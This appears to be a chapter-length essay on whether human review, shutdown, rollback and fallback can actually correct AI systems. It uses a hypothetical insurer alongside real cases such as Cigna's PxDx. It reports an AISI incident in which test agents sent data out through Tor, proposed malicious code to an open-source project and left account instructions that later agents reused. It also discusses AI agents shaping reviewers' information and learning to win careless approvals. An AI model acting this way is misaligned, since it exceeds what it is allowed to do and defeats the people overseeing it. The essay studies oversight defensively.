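In every row of this table, the insurer can truthfully say that a person approves each claim.

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, published in 2023 by the investigative newsroom ProPublica, reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, while five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. A system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna would pay for, and doctors signed off on denials of the mismatched claims in batches. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to do 50 at a time.

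Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx sped up payment for common, relatively cheap procedures, and that the review took place after treatment and so denied nobody care. It also said that the system only matched codes and did not use AI. PxDx was a simple algorithm, so the case is not evidence about the judgement of modern AI. If the codes were enough to decide a claim, a doctor who read the file might have changed few decisions. But in that case the doctor's signature added nothing to the decision, although patients and regulators could reasonably have taken it as a sign of medical review.

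### What checking does to the checker

More time per file would help, but reviewers would still have trouble staying attentive. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial plants and aircraft. Companies automate a job because they think a machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine. She cited vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. When a computer weighs more information than a person can, or does it faster, the person can't follow how it decided, only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Operators also lose the skill to do the work unaided. Bainbridge ran no experiment of her own, but later cases fit her account.

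One of these was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s that Mikey Dickerson describes in Military Times. It often stopped with a poorly explained error message, and the operator had to press P to proceed. Because the errors rarely meant anything, operators did this dozens or hundreds of times a day. Software faults caused six overdoses, three of them fatal. In one case, an operator restarted the machine several times and delivered repeated overdoses. People may also fail to intervene when the danger is visible. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of participants let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road.

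The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses appeared mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, and combinations did better in tasks that involved creating something. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination tended to outperform both, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

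These results suggest that a reviewer is unlikely to make a good claims system more accurate. As AI improves, it will overtake people at more tasks, and their corrections will more often be mistakes. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before today's models, and they measured average performance. An insurer wants a veto mainly for the rare period when its system has gone wrong, and average performance on ordinary cases is weak evidence of how well a veto would work then.

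Lawmakers have mostly assumed that oversight works. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made without a person, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded from experimental research that people generally can't do what the policies ask. Worse, the policies can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable because a person is nominally in charge. He did not measure how each policy had worked in practice. He would require an agency to show that its proposed form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. The insurer could do this by testing its reviewers on a few hundred files with known errors before it delegates any decisions.

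AI agents may make the problem harder. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities the overseer needs. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. Users begin to approve its requests without looking closely, and take shortcuts such as treating fluent writing as a sign of accuracy. Even experienced programmers assume that an agent's plan faithfully describes what it will do. As users engage less, they know less about the state of the work and find it harder to step in.

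Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, a tired user's careless approval counts as a success. The agent may then learn, without anyone intending it, to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make more careless approvals likely. The insurer would run the same risk if it retrained its system on the refusals that reviewers had confirmed.

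Their position paper draws on other people's studies, some of them early or about different activities such as essay writing, and does not test the feedback loop. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, point to decades of research in which people sometimes relied too much on automation but sometimes rejected it after seeing it make a mistake. They think what matters is whether the person has the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest the system's output.

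### Deciding what the decision-maker sees

Information is the easiest of these to take away without anyone noticing. Suppose the insurer's system writes the reviewer a half-page summary of each refusal. One summary mentions that a page is missing but leaves out that the hospital has offered to send it. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time would approve the refusal, because it is correct on the evidence she has. If the system also decides which claims count as urgent, it controls which of its refusals reach her. The system has then in effect already decided most of the cases she sees, even though she has the final say on each one.

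In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) finds precedents in imperial China, where emperors held the right to decide but could not read everything. Tang emperors used palace eunuchs as messengers to send military orders quickly. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to put some reports forward and delay others, which let them determine which problems the emperor treated as urgent. Drafters have a similar advantage, because approving a polished draft is much less work than consulting the records behind it.

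Another precedent concerns what people risk by disagreeing. Zhao Gao, a chancellor of the Qin dynasty, brought a deer to court, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer. A reviewer at the insurer might risk losing a bonus. Mondaq makes the same point about a reviewer who may reject an output but must clear several hundred items by the end of the day.

Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu interprets this as smooth administration absorbing failures before the public can see them. But capable governments may simply have fewer failures, and a count of public incidents can't separate the two explanations. The history supports the argument better, although a claims system can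 shape decisions just because somebody asked it to keep its summaries short, while a chancellor usually wanted power.

The insurer can limit this influence by letting reviewers open the full file and by having a separate team, or a fixed rule, choose which cases they see. Some cases should be chosen at random, including from those the system marked as routine.

### The school strike in Minab

Military targeting leaves less time for review, and its mistakes can be far worse. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Palantir's Maven, a targeting system with AI features, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports both facts, but they do not establish whether AI selected the school or what the people who approved the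 strike knew.

The causes are in dispute. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

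A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but this does not show how long anyone spent on the school, because many teams may have worked at once and planners may have chosen some targets long before.

Amodei's statement that a human decides is compatible with all the proposed explanations, each of which would call for a different remedy. If the intelligence was out of date, an officer might have approved the strike even after studying the same record for an hour, and would have needed a recent image from another source. If somebody ignored a warning, the failure lay in how it reached the person with authority or in what that person did with it. If officers trusted the software too much, they may have needed more time, different training or a rule that made them check the target independently. To distinguish these explanations, investigators would need to know who approved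 the strike, what the screen showed, how old the images were and where any warnings went.

### Helping reviewers to disagree

Mitchell and colleagues divide their remedies between the companies that build AI agents and the organisations that use them. Builders can have users record their own decision before seeing the agent's, so that its answer does not influence theirs. They can also group related actions into one review, leave mechanical checks to software, and request approval only for decisions that need judgement. Organisations can schedule breaks, move people between tasks, and have them regularly work without AI. They should also choose reviewers who gain nothing from an approval, and drop targets that reward speed.

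The insurer could start by having people review only refusals, since wrongful refusals do the most harm. At 1,000 refusals a day and five minutes each, this takes about ten reviewers. For 100 of these files, chosen at random, the reviewer would decide whether to pay the claim before seeing the system's answer. If this takes ten minutes instead of five, it adds about eight hours of work a day, or one more reviewer. The insurer then gets a daily measure of how often an independent person disagrees with its system, which it can't get from reviewers who have already seen the answer.

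These measures have drawbacks besides the cost of wages. According to Mitchell and colleagues, early evidence suggests that people may dislike systems that make them think harder. Tracking how reviewers work is also a form of workplace surveillance, and staff who know that the company times them may leave files open while they do something else. The list combines methods from other fields with some new proposals, and nobody has yet shown how well they work together for AI agents.

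### When the veto-holder is wrong

Reviewers make mistakes too, and with an accurate system they may make more than they correct. Suppose that ten of the insurer's 1,000 daily refusals are wrong. Its reviewers correct six of them, but they also overturn 2% of the 990 correct refusals, about 20 a day. Review then increases the number of errors from ten a day to about 24.

Those errors are not equally bad, however. Paying a claim that the policy doesn't cover costs the insurer money, while refusing a claim that it does cover may deprive a patient of months of treatment. Leaving wages aside, the review is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a wrongful payment. The review is also more valuable when the system fails, so it may be worth having even if it does slight net harm in most years. If drift raised the number of wrongful refusals to 100 a day,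 the same reviewers would leave 40 of them standing and wrongly overturn 18 correct refusals, making 58 errors instead of 100.

In other critical functions, the balance can be less favourable. A grid operator who suspends an AI system that is working properly during a heatwave may cause the blackout he feared, and soldiers may die if an officer blocks a justified strike. Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who conclude that oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned. They argue that nobody has demonstrated alignment good enough for this, and that approval from inattentive users would be poor evidence of it.

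Veto-holders can also abuse their power. A reviewer might approve a friend's claim, take a bribe or treat some patients worse than others. A manager could use the veto to refuse expensive patients whose claims the system would have paid. The insurer can prevent this last abuse by letting reviewers turn a refusal into a payment but not the reverse. Similarly, an officer's power to stop a strike need not include the power to order one. A one-way veto would not be safe for a power grid, where doing nothing can also cause harm. The rules could let one person suspend a whole system immediately but require written reasons and a second person's confirmation within a day or two.

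Reviewers also need checking. IMDA suggests using data to find reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from the norm, since this may be a sign of compromised oversight. But if everyone else approves cases without reading the files, this method could penalize the one reviewer who reads them. A second reviewer should therefore examine the disputed cases before anyone draws conclusions about the first.

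### How competition hollows out a veto

The cost of a veto depends mostly on how many decisions it covers. Reading only the refusals would cut the insurer's cost from $3.33 per claim handled to about 33 cents, and reading only 50 urgent refusals for 20 minutes each would cut it to about seven cents. Apart from the expense of a fallback, the power to suspend the system costs almost nothing until somebody uses it. A single firm could probably afford to keep checkpoints and a power of suspension while its rivals did without, but it could hardly keep 104 reviewers for long.

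Competing firms may nevertheless keep their reviewers' signatures, because a signature reassures customers and provides somebody to blame even when nobody reads the files. The Straits Times cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because, like the front of a car, they absorb the impact when the larger system fails. A firm that wants to save money therefore has little reason to abolish its veto openly. It can keep the job title and cut the time per file from five minutes to ten seconds without outsiders seeing any difference.

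Progress in AI adds to this pressure because reviewers get more files with fewer obvious mistakes. Suspension is less affected because it relies on totals rather than on someone's attention to thousands of files. However, managers may become more reluctant to stop a system that so much depends on.

Good records can show whether a human veto works, but the most obvious records can mislead. An approval log shows that somebody clicked a button, but not that they reviewed the decision. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, and warns that a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but it may equally mean that the system makes few mistakes. A perfect reviewer who reads 96 files a day will overturn about one refusal a day if ten in 1,000 are wrong, but only about one every ten working days if one in 1,000 is wrong. In the second case, her record will look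 much like that of a colleague who approves every refusal without reading the file.

Review times are more informative, especially when compared with the difficulty of each file. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers slow down for complicated cases and ask for more information when the stakes rise. The insurer could also log which documents each reviewer opened, whether managers let the reviewer's decisions stand, and how many of the refusals reviewers approved were later overturned on appeal.

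The most direct evidence comes from planting known errors among the reviewers' real files, the same test used for the monitor. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend this. The result does not depend on how accurate the system is, and a reviewer can't pass by leaving a file open on the screen. Five files a day from an outside auditor would take the insurer's reviewers 25 minutes in total and produce about 100 test cases in a month. If the reviewers caught 60 of them, their true detection rate would probably be between 50% and 70%, precise enough to distinguish them from people who approve everything.

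## Stopping the system, undoing its decisions and running without it

Suppose the insurer's managers accept that their system wrongly refuses complicated claims, and they switch it off. The next morning 10,000 claims arrive, and the company has far fewer than the 104 reviewers it would need to read them. Hospitals complain about late payments, patients postpone treatment, and within a week the managers switch the system back on. Managers who foresee these problems may never use their veto, even though the company's rules give them one.

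Carrying out a correction takes four separate acts, and any of them can fail while the others succeed.

| Act | At the insurer | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping new actions | The system decides no more claims | A copy on another server keeps working |
| Cancelling actions under way | Staff hold back letters and payments | A connected service has already accepted the instruction |
| Repairing past actions | Staff find the wrongful refusals and pay the claims | The records do not show which refusals to reread |
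| Keeping the function running | Somebody or something else decides today's claims | The staff have left, or the earlier model has the same fault |

### Stopping an agent and what it set in motion

An AI agent is usually an ordinary program that sends text to a model on another computer and carries out the instructions that come back. Closing the program stops one copy of the agent, but other copies and any jobs the agent has scheduled elsewhere keep running.

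The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave advice on stopping AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice is interim and that formal guidance will replace it. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the agency wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" quickly and to keep logs that tie each action to a particular system or user. According to an opinion article in Gulf News, the agency also advises that ending an agent's own processes may not be enough, so emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the computers that run their models. Cutting those links prevents every copy of the agent from choosing a next step.

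Instructions the system has already sent are harder to stop. The Gulf News article points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment order it has already sent to another system. It adds that a dashboard showing no activity can suggest that the problem is over while connected services are still carrying out earlier instructions. At the insurer, a refusal may already have reached the hospital's billing agent, which then cancels the patient's operation. In a military example from Eurasia Review, an operator suspends a logistics system and sees a confirmation on the screen while a second agent keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service. The insurer therefore needs a list of every outside system that acts on its decisions and a way to send each one a correction.

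The British institute AISI had to stop its own agents in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the agents had open internet access and the developers' filters against cyberattacks were off. On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agents' activity within minutes and found that one had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, they ended every run and isolated the machines. Later that day the institute disabled access to the models for all users, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

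That hour covers only the time taken to stop the behaviour, which had begun on 25 July. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that the most serious sequence lasted 34.5 hours. The institute had no system built to monitor the tests in real time, so noticing the behaviour took up most of the correction time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, said afterwards that detecting incidents after the fact will not be enough.

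Ending the runs also failed to remove what the agents had left behind. One agent had posted public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents in the same exercise found and used them. AISI worked with GitHub to remove the leftover material and warn the people the agents had contacted. It also had to review all 122 runs, using automated searches and expert readers, to establish that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. It found no resulting real-world harm, partly because a human maintainer had rejected the malicious code.

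The institute also paused its most dangerous cyber tests, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work about two months later. A testing institute can survive a pause of that length, but an insurer that decided no claims for two months would leave about 600,000 patients waiting.

A default rule for uncertain cases can get a system stopped sooner. Gulf News reports that for its most severe monitoring alerts, OpenAI pauses the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Drift develops more slowly, so the insurer could allow more time. If the running total of refusals passes its limit and an audit has not explained the rise within ten days, people could take over all refusals of complicated claims until the audit explains it.

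### California's plans for an emergency shutoff

The insurer can switch off only its own system. Governments have begun to consider whether they should be able to switch off a model for everyone.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 asking officials and outside experts to propose changes to state law. One proposal was a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation continually checking that it works (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). The order did not require any company to build one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely.

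The experts' recommendations came out in November and will not be binding unless lawmakers adopt them. Officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, although the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order when the danger had passed. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power is meant for cases where a company refuses to act, and that developers would have to show that they can shut down their models.

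Whether such a switch can work is also unsettled. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), Jason Goldman, one of those experts, counts reliable shutdown among the hardest questions in AI safety governance. A developer can turn off the model on its own computers but has no control over copies that other people run independently.

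The insurer's drift would never trigger such an order. The recommendations cover only catastrophic risk, which state law currently defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage. Ten wrongful refusals a day fall far short of that. But if the insurer rents its model from a developer and the state halts that model for reasons unrelated to claims, the insurer's claims processing still stops the same day. Officials might therefore hesitate to halt a dangerous model if thousands of insurers, hospitals and banks had no other way to work.

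### When the earlier version has the same fault

Rolling back to an earlier version is the fastest repair when an update caused the drift, as OpenAI showed with GPT-4o. It doesn't help if the cause lies outside the model. The veterans' risk algorithm lost accuracy without changing, so there was no better version to restore. Similarly, if an insurer's system starts refusing a hospital's patients because the hospital changed its forms, last year's model may refuse them too.

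Before switching, the insurer can test whether rolling back would help by running both versions on the same 15,000 complicated claims from the past 30 days, without sending out any of the answers. The current version refused 3,300 of them, compared with 3,000 at its launch rate. If the launch version refuses about 3,000, the model has changed, and rolling back should help. If it also refuses about 3,300, the claims have changed, and the insurer must fix its rules on paperwork instead. This comparison cannot reveal a fault that both versions share, so the insurer should also check the launch version against the doctors' baseline decisions.

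An old version may also fail because it has no data on drugs approved since its launch, or because it is no longer compatible with the software around it. The insurer should therefore run the stored version on a sample of new claims every few months, to find such problems before it needs the model.

### Finding 900 refusals among 900,000 decisions

Stopping the drift does not help the patients the system has already refused. If the drift ran for 90 days at ten wrongful refusals a day, the insurer has to find and correct 900 refusals among 900,000 decisions. How long it takes to find them depends on what the insurer recorded. The table assumes that ten reviewers work on the repair and that each needs five minutes to check whether the stated reason for a refusal is valid.

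| What the records let the insurer pick out | Files to reread | Hours | Working days for ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it rereads every decision | 900,000 | 75,000 | 938 |
| Refusals | 90,000 | 7,500 | 94 |
| Refusals of complicated claims | 9,900 | 825 | 10 |
| Those that gave a missing page as the reason | 1,800 | 150 | 2 |

Each row covers the same 900 patients. Without useful records, the last patient would wait almost four years. If the insurer kept the reason for each refusal, the repair takes two days and costs about $6,000 in wages at $40 an hour. An insurer that deleted its logs after 30 days could find only the most recent 300 patients.

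A useful record contains the file as the system saw it, the version of the model and its instructions, the reason given, and any messages to or from other systems. If the insurer has kept all this and the launch version, it can run the refused claims through that version and start with the ones that would have been paid. The records should come from the systems that send letters and move money because, as Eurasia Review argues, a model's own account cannot establish that an intervention worked.

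Even a short list needs careful reading, because readers who recognise 60% of the wrongful refusals will find only 540 of the 900. Adding a second reader whose mistakes were independent of the first's would raise this to 84%, or 756 patients. The insurer should begin with patients who have not yet had the treatment, since a reversal can still change what happens to them. It should reopen the files itself instead of inviting appeals, because the sickest patients are the least likely to appeal.

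The old refusals can also cause new ones. If the insurer later retrains its system on the past year's decisions, the training data will include the 900 mistakes as examples of correct decisions. Staff therefore need to correct or remove those records before any model, including a replacement, learns from them.

### Taking back part of the authority

A correction can withdraw only part of a system's authority. On 11 November 2026, California barred the driverless cars of Waymo, a robotaxi company, from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. After the ban, it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars kept driving in cities, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis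 crash far less than humans* (2026).

This reversal was unusually easy to carry out. Freeways are clearly defined, so both the company and the state could tell whether the cars stayed off them. Passengers could still take slower roads or ride with a human driver. But riding with a human driver may be more dangerous, if Waymo's safety advantage holds on freeways. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This was also Waymo's second such pause of 2026, so the company had already restored the cars' permission to use freeways once and then had to withdraw it again.

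The insurer could draw a similar line around complicated claims. It needs 104 reviewers to replace its system entirely. It would need 21 if people decided only the 500 complicated claims a day, at 20 minutes each, and five if they checked only the 110 of those that the system would refuse. The line is less clear than a freeway, because someone has to define which claims are complicated. The definition should be a fixed rule, such as more than one diagnosis or a bill above a certain amount, because a system that sorted the claims itself could label difficult ones as simple and keep deciding them.

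Once an AI system's authority has been withdrawn, it should be restored only by a deliberate decision. Eurasia Review notes that restarting a process does not show that anyone has understood the problem. The insurer should decide in advance who may approve a restart, and the manager responsible for costs should not be able to approve one alone.

### Fallback capacity

A fallback keeps the function running without the AI system that normally runs it. It can be an earlier model, another company's model, simple software with fixed rules, or people. The insurer would probably combine several. The launch version or fixed rules could decide the 9,500 simple claims, and 21 people could decide the complicated ones. Without any software, those 21 people would decide about 2,000 claims a day at five minutes each, and the backlog would grow by 8,000 a day, so they would also need an agreed order of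 urgency.

How quickly a fallback must take over differs widely between critical functions. An insurer has a few days before delays do serious harm, so it can call people in from other jobs. A grid operator may have only minutes, so the people who would take over must already be on shift. Organisations can also reduce the work that a fallback must cover. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the cyber security agencies of five countries, including the Australian Signals Directorate, suggests eliminating low-value processes as an alternative to handing them to agents. If the insurer stopped requiring a full set of documents for low-value claims, its staff would have less to do if its system stopped.

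Human skill is the part of a fallback most likely to decline unnoticed. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The plausible range for this fall of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

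The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the result is striking if the AI caused it. But the study was observational, so something else may have been the cause. The centres' workload rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, which could have made the doctors hurry. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had previously achieved alone. This suggests that something else had also changed, perhaps the workload or the kind of patient. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors would have recovered.

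If the decline was real, deciding difficult cases alone one day a month may not be enough to maintain a claims reviewer's skills. These doctors got much more practice than that, since they still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI.

### Authority that comes back to people who cannot use it

The same problem arises on a much larger scale. Some writers on AI safety argued in 2026 that AI systems in charge of a government or an AI company might one day hand authority back. The systems might conclude that people had been wrong to delegate so much, or finish a limited task and stop. They might need to become more capable to go any further, and find that they could not make the more capable versions trustworthy. Even systems with bad aims might be honest enough to admit that they should not be in charge. People should therefore keep the institutions that would receive this authority.

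Critics replied that an institution can keep its formal role while its members lose the ability to do its work. A committee that reads an AI system's proposals practises judging solutions, but not finding the options, ordering the steps or deciding under pressure. Organisations also tend to delegate the most expensive decisions first, which are the ones that people learned judgement from. As long as the AI performs well, nothing exposes the loss, and the committee's comments may sound competent for years after its members have become unable to write the proposals themselves.

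The prediction that AI systems would return authority is speculative. The reply to it is more useful, because it also applies to an insurer that can switch off its system whenever it likes. That insurer may still have a claims department on its organisation chart but nobody there who can decide a claim.

### Drills

The direct way to find out whether an organisation can run without an AI system is to try it. An article in Eurasia Review recommends that military operators practise essential functions without AI, so that they never become too dependent on it to withdraw its authority. Aviation has faced a milder form of this problem. In 2013, after finding an increase in manual flying errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often.

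Once a month, without warning, the insurer could order its system to stop deciding complicated claims. Staff would measure the time until the last decision left any connected system, using the records of letters and payments instead of the system's status screen. They should report the slowest case as well as the average, because one queued refusal that goes out a day late can still deprive a patient of an operation. Then 21 people would decide the day's complicated claims, including some planted files with known answers. Comparing their speed and error rate with earlier drills would show whether the manual fallback was getting worse. Once or twice a year, staff could also practise repair by finding 50 invented wrongful refusals hidden in old records.

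A drill day costs $6,720 in wages for 21 reviewers. Twelve a year cost about $81,000, or roughly two cents per claim. Drills also put patients at risk, since tired or rusty staff will make mistakes on real files. To catch these mistakes, the insurer can have the system decide the same claims in the background and recheck any where the answers differ, as long as reviewers don't see the system's answers before making their own decisions.

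### Whether fallback survives competition

The cost depends on what the 21 people do the rest of the time. If the insurer already employs ten reviewers to read refusals, it needs 11 more. Keeping those 11 on standby full-time costs about 35 cents per claim, or $1.3 million a year. Former claims staff who now do other work in the company would add little cost beyond the drills, but they would have the least practice.

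Standby staff look like a waste of money while the AI performs well. Suppose a stop without a fallback would cost the insurer $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Spending $1.3 million a year on standby staff is worthwhile if the chance of a stop is above about 6.4% a year. At that risk, the company still has a 52% chance of going ten years without one. After ten such years, a manager could propose closing the standby team because it had cost $13 million and never been needed, but ten years without a stop are weak evidence that the risk was below 6.4%.

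Outsiders can hardly tell whether an operator has a working fallback for its AI system. A written recovery plan doesn't show whether anyone can carry it out, and an operator that dismisses its standby staff looks more efficient than competitors that keep theirs, until it has to stop the system. If operators published the results of drills held on dates a regulator chose, outsiders could see which fallbacks work.

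A single firm has more reason to keep a fallback than to keep most of the other safeguards, because a fallback helps with drift and also when the AI provider has an outage, hackers get in, or a government halts the model. The insurer itself bears much of the loss from these other events, whereas wrongful refusals mainly harm patients.

As AI improves, human fallback in particular becomes harder to maintain. Stops become rarer, so staff get less practice and managers see less reason to pay for that practice. People also fall further behind the system. A week without it is a nuisance when they decide claims almost as well, but when they are far slower and make more mistakes, each stop does more harm and takes more courage to order. If cheap automation lets the insurer grow to 50,000 claims a day, it would need 105 reviewers instead of 21. A second AI system could handle that volume at little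 extra cost, provided it does not go wrong in the same way as the first.

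## A choice of AI providers

The insurer could rent that second system from a different company. The two models may catch each other's faults, a working alternative lets the insurer drop a model that has gone wrong, and a supplier has less power to dictate terms when its customer can leave. Each of these benefits requires something different, so a firm that signs a second contract may get only one of them.

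| Benefit | What the insurer needs | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Catching faults | Models that go wrong on different claims | Shared training data or a shared base model |
| Replacing a bad model | A second model that staff have already connected and tested | A cloud provider that both models depend on |
| Resisting a supplier's terms | A believable threat to leave | A slow switch, or rivals that insist on the same terms |

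Brand names are a poor guide to whether two AI systems will fail independently. Two companies can build their claims products on the same base model, the general model that developers retrain for particular jobs. Different base models can be trained on much the same public text, and unrelated models can run in the same data centre, where one outage stops both. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

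### When checkers share a cause

Suppose three AI models check every refusal, and each misses 10% of the wrongful ones. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of wrongful refusals. With ten wrongful refusals a day, all three would miss one about every 100 days.

Now suppose half of each model's misses have a cause that all three share, such as the same misreading of the policy. All three then miss 5% of wrongful refusals together. Each also misses about 5.3% of the remainder for reasons of its own, which brings its total to 10%. The chance that all three miss is

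5% + 95% × (5.3%)³ ≈ 5%

so a wrongful refusal gets past them every two days, 50 times as often as before. Engineers call this common-cause failure, meaning that several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies this calculation to AI auditors. If the insurer adds checkers with the same weakness, only the second term shrinks, and the first stays at 5% however many it adds.

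| Checkers | Wrongful refusals that all of them miss | How often one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Three, fully independent | 0.1% | Every 100 days |
| Three, with half their misses shared | 5.0% | Every 2 days |
| A hundred, with half their misses shared | 5.0% | Every 2 days |
| Two that share half their misses, and one independent | 0.5% | Every 19 days |

Checkers that have no parts in common can also fail together, because some claims are hard for all of them. Suppose a checker misses 60% of wrongful refusals among complicated claims, which make up 5% of all claims, and 2% among simple ones. A test with wrongful refusals spread evenly over all claims would give a miss rate of about 5%, so the insurer would expect one of its ten daily wrongful refusals to get through every two days. But all ten are complicated claims, so about six get through each day.

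### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. They had hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority result. This method depends on the versions failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

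Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200 trial cases, the researchers ran it on a million random ones. Six programs never failed, and the worst succeeded in 99% of cases. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed, about ten times the 126 cases expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

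Shared teaching did not explain this, since all the common faults found in the first analysis involved programs from both universities. The students had made similar mistakes in the same difficult places. Four of them, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles always gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicted, not that it was useless. They also warned that a single, fairly small program might not represent others.

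*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the trial cases. These programs failed together in 429 of the million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many had the same geometrical fault, drawing the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

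Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three that decided by majority. It protected well against a fault in one program, and most of the improvement came from outvoting a few very bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting barely protected against the fault that many programs shared. A program that did worse than 95% of the others failed 429 times, and a group of three at the same rank failed 419 times.

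A second supplier protects the insurer if an update spoils one supplier's model, a case that resembles the one very bad program. A misunderstanding common to all the models, such as treating any missing page as a valid reason for refusal, resembles the circle.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues measured how often pairs of models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and four possible answers per question, pairs agreed in 60% of such cases. Picking wrong answers at random would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, pairs agreed in 42% of cases, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and design.

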